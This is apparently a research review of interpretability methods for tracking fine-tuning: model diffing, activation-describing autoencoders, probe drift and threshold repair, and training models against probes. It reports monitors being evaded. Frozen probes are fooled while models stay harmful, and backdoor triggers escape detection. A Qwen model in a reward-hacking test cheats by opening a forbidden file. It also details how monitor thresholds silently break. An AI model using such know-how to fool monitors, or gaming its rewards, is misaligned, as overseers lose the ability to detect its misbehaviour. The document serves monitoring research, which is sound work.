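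A developer who measures a drift of 25% still doesn't know what to fix. Model diffing compares two models to identify what training changed. Anthropic likens it to the tools that show programmers the 50 changed lines in a million-line program.

The simplest method is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a strong bias in the activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. To work out the subject of the fine-tuning data, they examined this difference and added it to the activations as a steering vector. The method doesn't need prompts on that subject, so an auditor can use it without knowing the subject beforehand.

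A crude comparison of activations can miss what fine-tuning changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, notes that naively comparing activations before and after supervised fine-tuning suggests that it barely disturbs the model's geometry. A sparse autoencoder can instead split the activations into features, which can then be compared one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment. OpenAI first selected the features whose activations differed most between the two models, to get a shortlist for closer study.

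Researchers can also compare neurons, which doesn't require a separate network. Unlike directions in the residual stream, neurons keep their numbering after fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the same neuron in both models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, which weakens the usual reason for avoiding neurons.

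*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between a model with safety training and one without. It then copied activations from one model into the other to find how many of the top-scoring neurons were needed to strongly affect safety. This second step is important because a neuron's activation can change a lot without affecting safety.

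Fine-tuning could also give a neuron a new effect on the output while the neuron still responds to the same requests. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* identified neurons involved in refusal and found that steering them changed the behaviour of fine-tuned models but had little effect on base models. It suggests that the structure already exists in the base model and that alignment training connects it to refusal. If so, comparing activations alone would miss the change.

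### Putting a shift into words

Researchers also train language models to interpret activations. Earlier work often trained them on questions with known answers, which limited the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to label what the activations mean. The trained autoencoders captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

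The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

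The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records referred to a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, an objection summed up in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). The two copies normally train first on summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these summaries with implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two copies had apparently developed a code that let them reconstruct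 activations but would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing and translating the descriptions, which hardly affected reconstruction. But a code made of consistently false statements would survive paraphrase as well as true descriptions do.

To interpret fine-tuning, the tool has to describe the difference between two activations, but its training includes no such differences. It can apparently describe some inputs unlike those it was trained on. According to *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, a describer trained on whole activations also gives coherent descriptions of single feature directions, though it is unclear why. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested sums and differences of activations with word analogies. When activations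 were combined in the pattern "king minus man plus woman", 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer, and hardly any named the subtracted word.

They then applied the tool to models trained to conceal a secret word, using 20 versions of each of four original models. The difference in activations revealed the word for most of them. The best token position varied but often came before the user's message, so the model didn't have to write anything. Some successes meant little, because the tool's output included "book" for nearly every model, including those with a different secret. Further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% for new versions of a Qwen model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a Gemma model.

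The tool was less successful with emergent misalignment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave an auditing agent the output of each method for three misaligned Qwen models and graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. Minder and colleagues' simpler method averaged 3.55 and the autoencoder 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions often began with the style of the text, such as "blog-style article", and the agent mistook this for the main finding. Autoencoders can also fail after heavy fine-tuning. One trained on Qwen2.5-7B still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions but was useless on the programming version, which had been trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens.

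De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to take a direction and write text that activates it. The reward is the highest cosine between the direction and the original model's activations on the text. These examples are easier to check than descriptions because anyone can run the text through the original model and repeat the measurement. The method also has no second network with which the trained model could develop a code.

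They tested it on steering vectors for known concepts. A judge read eight texts per vector and picked the concept from ten candidates:

| Source of the texts | Difference of means, 334 concepts (%) | Trained vectors, 119 behaviours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to write examples | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Search of a 10-million-token collection | 61.4 | 51.3 |

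Choosing from ten candidates is much easier than naming an unknown shift from scratch, so these figures overstate how well the method would do in an audit. In a second test, which was closer to an audit, De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-1 LoRA additions, each of which made it produce certain words after a trigger. At rank 1, the two thin matrices are vectors. One detects the trigger and the other determines what the addition writes to the residual stream, so a researcher can interpret the fine-tuning from its weights without knowing the trigger.

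When the trigger was an ordinary word such as "Norway", 85% of the texts generated from the writing vector contained at least one of the hidden words, compared with 21% when it was a three-digit code. The detecting vector revealed 69% of the word triggers and none of the codes. A backdoor with a numerical password would therefore be hard to find this way, even in such a simple addition.

The examples also cover a direction's meaning too narrowly. Eight texts for the same direction tend to resemble each other, because the reward favours the single best match. When another model described sparse autoencoder features from these texts, its descriptions covered 38% of the passages that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. An auditor examining a shift caused by fine-tuning might correctly identify "investment tips" in the examples but miss that the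 model now gives reckless advice on everything.

A reading like this is best treated as a hypothesis, and re-extraction is a good way to test it. If an auditor suspects from the texts that fine-tuning made a model more reckless, they can write reckless and cautious prompts unrelated to investment, use them to extract a recklessness direction from both models, and check whether the shift lies along it.

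## Does a direction keep working after fine-tuning?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Both tested frozen probes, which are fitted on an original model and applied unchanged to an updated one. In June, Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often made such probes much less accurate. In October, Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that they lost almost no accuracy on models that had been through far more training. The answer affects whether a developer keeps one monitor through several releases or checks it after every fine-tuning run. It matters even more for drift detection, which needs the old direction to keep its meaning.

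### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four concepts: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six fixed layers. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways, using five types of quantisation and seven types of fine-tuning, and applied the frozen probes again. With five random seeds per combination, this gave 2,520 cases.

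| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 (%) | AUC ended below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three groups) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9 | 0 |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Quantisation is designed to keep a model's outputs the same, and it apparently keeps the activations much the same too. Fine-tuning is not designed to do this. QLoRA did the most damage, even though quantisation alone did almost none. But the QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figures average over general, safety and privacy data, so the difference in data may explain part of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA.

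Results varied even more across concepts than across updates. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantisation, which caused only 16 such drops in total. After fine-tuning alone, the rate must therefore have been at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal. Training a model to refuse did little damage to the refusal probe, but training it to rewrite private text did the most damage to the privacy probe. A developer therefore can't predict which monitors will fail just from the behaviour the training targets.

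### Tsatsos's transfer study

Tsatsos started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made its reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning each base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

The probes learned to separate the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in both groups, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data. He also computed a safety direction for each model, defined as the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts, and measured how far this direction had rotated.

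Distillation rotated the safety direction by 31° to 35° and instruction tuning by 17° to 34°, but the frozen probes' AUC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by just −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second test set, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. An earlier study, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), also found that probes for facts a chat model refuses to give often transfer from the base model to the chat model.

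Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

The probes that transferred were partly detecting alarming language, so a probe can transfer to an updated model without detecting the concept it is labelled with. On XSTest, the best classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, that classifier reached 0.64 and the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts on the base models, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. This partly agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that probes for malicious requests rely on wording.

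### Why a 30° turn can do little harm

Suppose that harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 4 apart. The probe projects activations onto the line between the centres. If fine-tuning rotates that line by 30° and leaves the centres 4 apart, their separation along the old direction falls to 4 × cos 30° = 3.46. The spread along that direction is still 1 because the clouds are round. A threshold halfway between the centres then classifies 95.8% of prompts correctly, down from 97.7%.

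In general, a turn of θ leaves a share cos θ of the separation. That is 87% at 30°, 50% at 60° and nothing at 90°. If d′ is the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by their standard deviation, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A 30° turn multiplies d′ by 0.87, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87.

The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Under this formula, a direction has to turn by about 36° before any probe's AUC can fall by 0.05, the drop that Duan counted as large. Every turn that Tsatsos measured was smaller than that. Duan reports changes in AUC but not angles, so the directions in that study could have turned further. In the GRPO-trained model described in the previous section, the direction turned by about 63° on average, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to 0.75.

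The clouds in real models aren't round, and on the distilled models Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine predicts. This is possibly because a probe's weights differ from the difference of means. If the safety direction turns partly into directions perpendicular to the weights, that part of the turn doesn't affect the scores. But the evidence comes from four model families, and the pattern did not hold for the chat models.

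Tsatsos's main comparison also does not show a small loss. Safe and unsafe prompts were slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, so a frozen probe could match its old AUC and still do worse than a new probe trained on the successor. The frozen probes' AUCs were 0.006 to 0.033 lower than those of new probes.

### What could explain the difference

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran a third test of this kind, on 18 combinations of a public model update and a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Their AUCs barely moved. The three designs differ in several ways at once:

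| Study | Update | What the probe reads | Layer | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA or QLoRA on a chat model | Last prompt token | Six fixed layers | −0.037 (LoRA) and −0.057 (QLoRA), medians |
| Tsatsos | Base model to distilled or chat model | Average of last eight tokens | Best layer | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | Public releases and training stages | Average over the prompt | Best layer | −0.006 to +0.005 |

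The amount of training can't explain this, since the distilled models were trained far more than Duan's LoRA models. Starting from a base model doesn't explain it either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the stages of OLMo, an open model family, using a direction for awareness of being tested. The base model's direction was 34° to 44° away from those of the later stages, which were almost identical to each other (cosines of at least 0.998). Updates to a post-trained model should then do less harm, yet Duan's models had been post-trained and Tsatsos's base models had not. Tsatsos also looked at some models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their safety directions had hardly turned, so we can't tell from them whether a probe survives a real change.

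LoRA does not always damage a direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA nine times, on general or safety data, and the median loss of AUC was only 0.009. They say the gap between their results and Duan's is unexplained, because the model, data, task and amount of training all differ.

The concept and the test set affect whether a direction keeps working, but they don't fully determine it. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models to refuse, using only 256 or 512 examples. The average AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.10. One of these models was Qwen2.5-7B, on which Duan's refusal probes, also trained on XSTest, had mostly kept working. The same model, prompts and layers therefore gave different results with different fine-tuning.

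Part of the difference between concepts arises because the same loss of separation lowers AUC less when AUC is near 1. By the formula above, Duan's typical refusal probe, which started at 0.993, would have had to lose about 35% of its separation for its AUC to fall by 0.05. The typical privacy probe, which started at 0.848, needed to lose only 19%. But privacy probes also lost a larger share of their separation, with the median losses in AUC corresponding to roughly 31% for privacy and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that details such as a phone number may be stored along directions with little variation, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than the directions for a broad concept like harm.

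The choice of layer explains some of the rest. Shire and Kim's AUCs changed by at most 0.006 at the layer where each probe worked best, but fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. Duan averaged results over fixed layers, both good and bad. Even so, the drop at the worst layer in Tsatsos's models was only 0.030, measured with a difference-of-means direction.

Token position looks like the most promising explanation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship moved between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the tokens of the text, but did less well at the position where the model forms its answer. That makes sense if post-training mostly changes how a model uses a text rather than how it represents it. Duan's probes read the token just before the answer, while the other two studies averaged over tokens of the prompt. Duan also found larger losses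 for probes that read the response than for probes that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030, in a check on 12 cases).

One of Shire and Kim's comparisons is consistent with this. Between the base OLMo-2 model and its supervised fine-tuned version, the AUC rose by 0.003 using activations averaged over the prompt and fell by 0.048 using the final token's activations. But the two models were also compared at different layers, and only the fine-tuned model's prompts were in a chat format.

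None of these studies varied the factors one at a time. An easy test would be to apply a probe that averages over tokens, at its best layer, to Duan's fine-tuned models. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the probing method and how much from the fine-tuning.

### How a stable AUC can hide a broken monitor

Suppose a monitor flags prompts that score above 0. Three harmful prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1, so the monitor makes no mistakes and its AUC is 1. Fine-tuning then lowers every score by 4, so the harmful prompts score −3, −2 and −1 and the harmless ones score −7, −6 and −5. The AUC is still 1 because every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, but the monitor no longer flags any of the harmful prompts.

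If fine-tuning translates the activations, adding the same vector t to each one, every score from a probe with weights w changes by w · t. The scores keep their order, so AUC stays the same. A rotation can change AUC because it changes the distance between the two groups along the probe's direction. AUC alone is therefore little evidence of whether a deployed threshold still works. Tsatsos mostly reports only AUC, as does Duan in the headline results.

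Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the original model, then kept that threshold when the model changed. When Mistral 7B went from base model to chat model, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An update from one Mistral chat model to the next instead made the probe miss more harmful prompts. The share it caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and at least halved in one. None of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

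Eight of those ten cases came from a first batch of nine, in which the chat models read text without their usual chat format. In a second batch, mostly with that format, only three of nine thresholds failed in either direction. The problem may therefore be less common in normal use than the overall count suggests.

The false positive rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the mean rises to 1, the threshold flags 9%. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 instead, it flags 6%, and if both happen, 19%. In the first batch, across all the layers that Shire and Kim tested, the false positive rate changed noticeably in 120 cases. To within a factor of 1.5, the changes in mean and spread together accounted for 103 of these cases, and the change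 in mean alone for only 32.

Even a shift in activations that is almost perpendicular to the probe's direction can move the false positive rate off its target if the shift is large enough. In one of the LoRA runs on safety data, the shift in the average harmless activation had a cosine of only 0.04 with the probe's direction. Yet the false positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of ten across the layers, compared with 1.6 after the same amount of training on general instructions. Shire and Kim think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, so even a short fine-tuning run can make the probe less reliable.

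Tsatsos's data show signs of the same problem. On the distilled models, the frozen probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models, although their AUC on that test set changed by no more than 0.042. Even without any update, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

A monitor can miss many cases even when the model has not changed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents with an AUC of 0.957. At a threshold chosen to keep false positives within 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it should have caught.

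### Repairing a stale probe

The most dependable repair is to run labelled prompts through the updated model and fit a new probe. In Duan's tests, this recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. It takes little computation, but it requires keeping suitable labelled prompts and validating the new probe.

If only the threshold has failed, harmless prompts are enough to repair it. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold to the level that 1% of them exceeded. In the toy example, this would put the threshold somewhere between −5 and −3. The false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine cases. But detection did not always recover. In the Mistral base-to-chat update, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

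The same stored prompts can show whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores, as in the bell-curve example. Their estimate flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

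#### Mapping new activations to old ones

A developer can also keep the old probe and convert the new activations into the form it expects. This needs no labels, only a set of prompts that both models have processed. If hᵢ is the original model's activation on prompt i and hᵢ′ is the updated model's, one looks for a matrix A and a vector c that minimise

Σ ‖Ahᵢ′ + c − hᵢ‖²

usually with a penalty on large entries in A. The probe then scores Ah′ + c in place of h′. For example, if fine-tuning has turned every activation (x, y) into (−y, x), a few prompts are enough to work out the reverse turn, and nobody has to know which of them are harmful. With thousands of dimensions, it takes many more prompts or a strong penalty.

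Duan tried this on 216 of the cases. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the results were much better than it required. The privacy probes started at an AUC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. Maps built from mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the map had captured real information about the update.

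The successful maps do more than undo a rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that a map of this kind restored full performance in all nine cases of drift during continued training, while a pure rotation recovered about half of the lost performance. The paper also describes a failure that no map can repair, where the activations no longer contain the information, so even newly trained probes lose accuracy.

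A map that restores AUC can still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Shire and Kim fitted maps in 27 cases, including their own LoRA runs. The false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with the penalised version and in 13 with a pure rotation. One likely reason is that the penalty pulls the mapped activations towards their average, which distorts the extreme scores that determine a 1% false positive rate. Developers should therefore reset the threshold after applying a map.

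#### Describing activations by their similarity to examples

Bakker and Louizos build probes that are less sensitive to updates from the start. They choose a set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. With k anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description of a prompt x is a list of k numbers:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

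A relative representation describes an activation by its angles to a set of anchors. With anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) becomes (45°, 45°). These angles stay the same if an update rotates the whole space, including the anchors, but they change if it shifts every point by the same vector.

In the main version, each h joins the activations from several layers into one long vector. The refusal training that lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the AUC of these probes by at most 0.042, and by at most 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, which the ordinary probes in this comparison did not do. Anchors at a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the 7-billion-parameter model. The benefit doesn't seem to come from angles cancelling out rotation, because the anchors' activations came from the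 original model and so did not rotate with everything else. Recomputing them with the updated model didn't reliably help.

Relative representations can also be used to transfer a probe between unrelated models, even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC, but some clearly failed. Probes transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether a mathematics answer would be correct scored 0.52 to 0.53. A probe trained on that model scored 0.79, so its activations did contain the information, but in a form that the transferred probes did not detect.

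### What this means for drift detection

A monitor only has to separate two groups of prompts, so it can still work when the direction has turned by 30°. Drift detection compares average scores from two models, so it is reliable only if a given score means the same thing in both.

Rotation breaks this assumption even when it hardly affects accuracy. If the honesty direction has turned by 30°, the old direction is a mixture:

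d_old = 0.87 d_new + 0.5 u

where u is perpendicular to the new honesty direction and might represent something quite different, such as formality. If fine-tuning makes the model's activations higher by 2 along u and changes nothing along d_new, the score on the old direction still rises by 1. The developer would report a change in honesty when the model had only become more formal. A frozen honesty probe could meanwhile have kept nearly all of its AUC, so a good AUC is not evidence that the drift score is valid.

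Translation is even harder to deal with, because it is what a drift score measures. Someone maintaining a monitor would treat a shift of w · t as an error, while someone looking for changes in the model would treat it as a finding. With Shire and Kim's safety-trained models, for example, a developer tracking a harmfulness direction on harmless prompts would have seen the scores rise after training that was meant to make the model safer.

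The label-free map can't show whether training changed the model's coordinates or its honesty. With an unpenalized offset c, a least-squares fit makes the average mapped activation equal to the original average on the prompts used for fitting, so the drift on those prompts is zero in every direction in either case. To keep any signal, the developer has to fit the map on one set of prompts, measure drift on another, and assume that the model's treatment of the first set should not have changed.

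With labelled prompts, the developer can make a better comparison by measuring where the neutral prompts fall between the negative and positive groups in each model. In the earlier worked example, the neutral activation scored 1.58, while the negative group averaged 0.32 and the positive group 3.48, so the neutral activation was 40% of the way from negative to positive. If fine-tuning adds 1 to all three scores, the neutral prompts stay at 40%, and the apparent drift disappears. If only the neutral score rises by 1, they move to 72%. This method also works with a newly extracted direction, so it can correct for rotation.

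But it would miss a model that had become less honest on every prompt, including those that tell it to be honest. Distinguishing this change from a harmless translation of the activations requires testing the model's behaviour as well as measuring its activations. Nghiem and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calibrating their drift monitor on the measured behaviour of fine-tuned models.

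## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor

Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's concept directions as a side effect. A developer can also target a direction deliberately, by rewarding the model for activations that a probe scores as harmless or honest. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that nobody should do this, and that developers should train only on a model's final output because they need the tools that inspect its internals to detect misbehavior. If training lowers a lie detector's score, the model may be lying less or the detector may be missing more of its lies, and the score alone can't show which.

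Training on outputs has a similar weakness, since a model that behaves well only during training still receives full reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues that superficial compliance could be harder if the objective covers what a model represents as well as what it writes. The essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* gives a precedent from biology, which is that people feel good or bad just from believing that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so the brain's reward seems to depend on its own internal representations. The essay still agrees with the critics about the straightforward version of the method for language models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes a middle position, that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others are better held in reserve.

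Much of the disagreement is about how training affects a probe and the behaviour it is supposed to detect, and researchers can test both effects.

### The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments

In September 2026, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen used probes as the only signal for making models safer. They chose two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusal direction. At each step, the model answered a few harmful and harmless requests, a probe scored every token of the answers at layer 19, and training adjusted a LoRA addition to reduce

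L = average of max(0, 1 + z(hₜ)) + β · KL

Here z(hₜ) is the probe's score for token t, and a positive score means harmful. A token that scores 2 adds a loss of 3, one that scores 0 adds 1, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The 1 is a margin, so the first term pushes each token's score slightly past the boundary at 0, to −1, and no further. The second term penalises the model for departing from the original model's next-word probabilities on harmless requests, and β sets its weight.

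The researchers compared a frozen probe, a continuously updated one and a retrained one. After every change to the model, they continued training the updated probe from its existing weights, using the new activations for the same labelled texts. They discarded the retrained probe each time and fitted a new one. They also tried a set of 16 nonlinear probes, which flagged a token as harmful if any of the 16 did.

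They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by how much real help they give with a harmful request. For each run, they picked the checkpoint that was least harmful on one set of requests while keeping 95% of its general ability, then tested it on 40 others:

| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
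| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together along the probe's direction until both were on the "harmless" side of the boundary. The same kind of shift can break a deployed threshold, but here training favored it because it lowered the probe loss.

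Updating the probe removes that shortcut. If all the activations shift by the same amount, the next update puts the boundary back between the two groups, and the loss returns. The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° during training as they followed the model's changing activations. The two methods worked about equally well overall, so how the probe is updated seems to matter less than whether it keeps up with the model.

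To improve honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained model objected that the animal was real. The gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint.

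New linear probes could still detect both harmfulness and dishonesty after training. On models trained against updated probes, they had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the originals. New linear probes also worked as well on the models that had evaded a frozen linear probe as on the originals.

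This is good evidence against the claim that training on a probe necessarily makes a concept unreadable. It is weaker evidence that auditors could catch whatever misbehaviour remains. The main test measured how the trained models represented answers from an existing dataset, not harmful answers they wrote themselves. On MASK, where honesty improved, a new probe had an AUC of only about 0.7, though it was no better on the original model. The researchers also tested readability only for the concept they had trained on, so a probe for another concept could have become less accurate unnoticed.

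### Less harmful answers, but few refusals

Training against a probe penalises bad answers but doesn't define a good one. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. StrongREJECT gives all of these answers low scores. The honesty training did not have this problem, and the models' answers stayed coherent.

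The safety gains persisted under some attacks but not after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing refusal directions raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, while the models trained with updated probes changed by at most 0.07. Training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model was at 0.12 after the same training. The researchers suggest that further training overrides the small LoRA addition, but they did not test this. A developer whose customers fine-tune its models could not rely on these safety gains.

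All of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 50 steps. Larger models trained for longer might find solutions that these did not.

### Losses and rewards

The method above sends the training gradient through the probe and into the activations. A developer can instead treat the score as a reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a model writes text y with probability p(y), and the probe gives that text a score s(y), the average score is the sum of p(y)s(y) over all possible texts. By the product rule, its gradient is

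∇E[s] = E[s ∇log p(y)] + E[∇s]

The first term makes low-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the score the same text receives, so it encourages the model to represent a harmful answer differently while still writing it. Training with the score as a reward uses only the first term.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this distinction in the ETH setting. They work at the interpretability company Goodfire, which has an interest in showing that such training is safe. For the reward, they had a frozen copy of the original model read each answer and scored its activations along a difference-of-means direction. Each cell gives the result for Mistral and then for Llama:

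| Training | Harmfulness on new requests | Safe requests answered (%) | AUC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 98 / 98 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Loss through an updated probe | 0.21 / 0.30 | 98 / 90 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 80 / 86 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

The reward made the models less harmful and left the original probe working, but it also made them refuse more safe requests. Using a different direction doesn't explain the difference, because the original type of probe also kept its AUC, at 0.84 to 0.86, when it served only as a reward. When Fel and colleagues added the probe loss to a setup that had left the original probe intact, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

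Training through the probe shifted the activations and also reduced the separation between harmful and harmless answers along the original direction. A uniform shift alone would have left the AUC unchanged, but after 400 updates, Mistral's original probe had an AUC of 0.30, worse than guessing. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. These results come from one run per setting.

A reward-hacking test with three runs per method showed the same pattern. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target number. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of cheating from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, and the models solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through it, but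 only to 87–90% when they did not.

Keeping gradients away from the probe doesn't prevent every failure. Under long training, the models learned to write moralising passages or repeated refusals, which also scored as harmless. More frequent refitting may not always be better either, because it can hide a feature from linear probes. When Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed a feature's direction from a small artificial network, a linear probe could still read the feature if they refitted the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, but only a nonlinear probe could read it at intervals of 10 steps or fewer. They found little sign of this in the language models, where nonlinear probes raised the AUC by just 0.02 to 0.04.

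### Earlier experiments with probes in training

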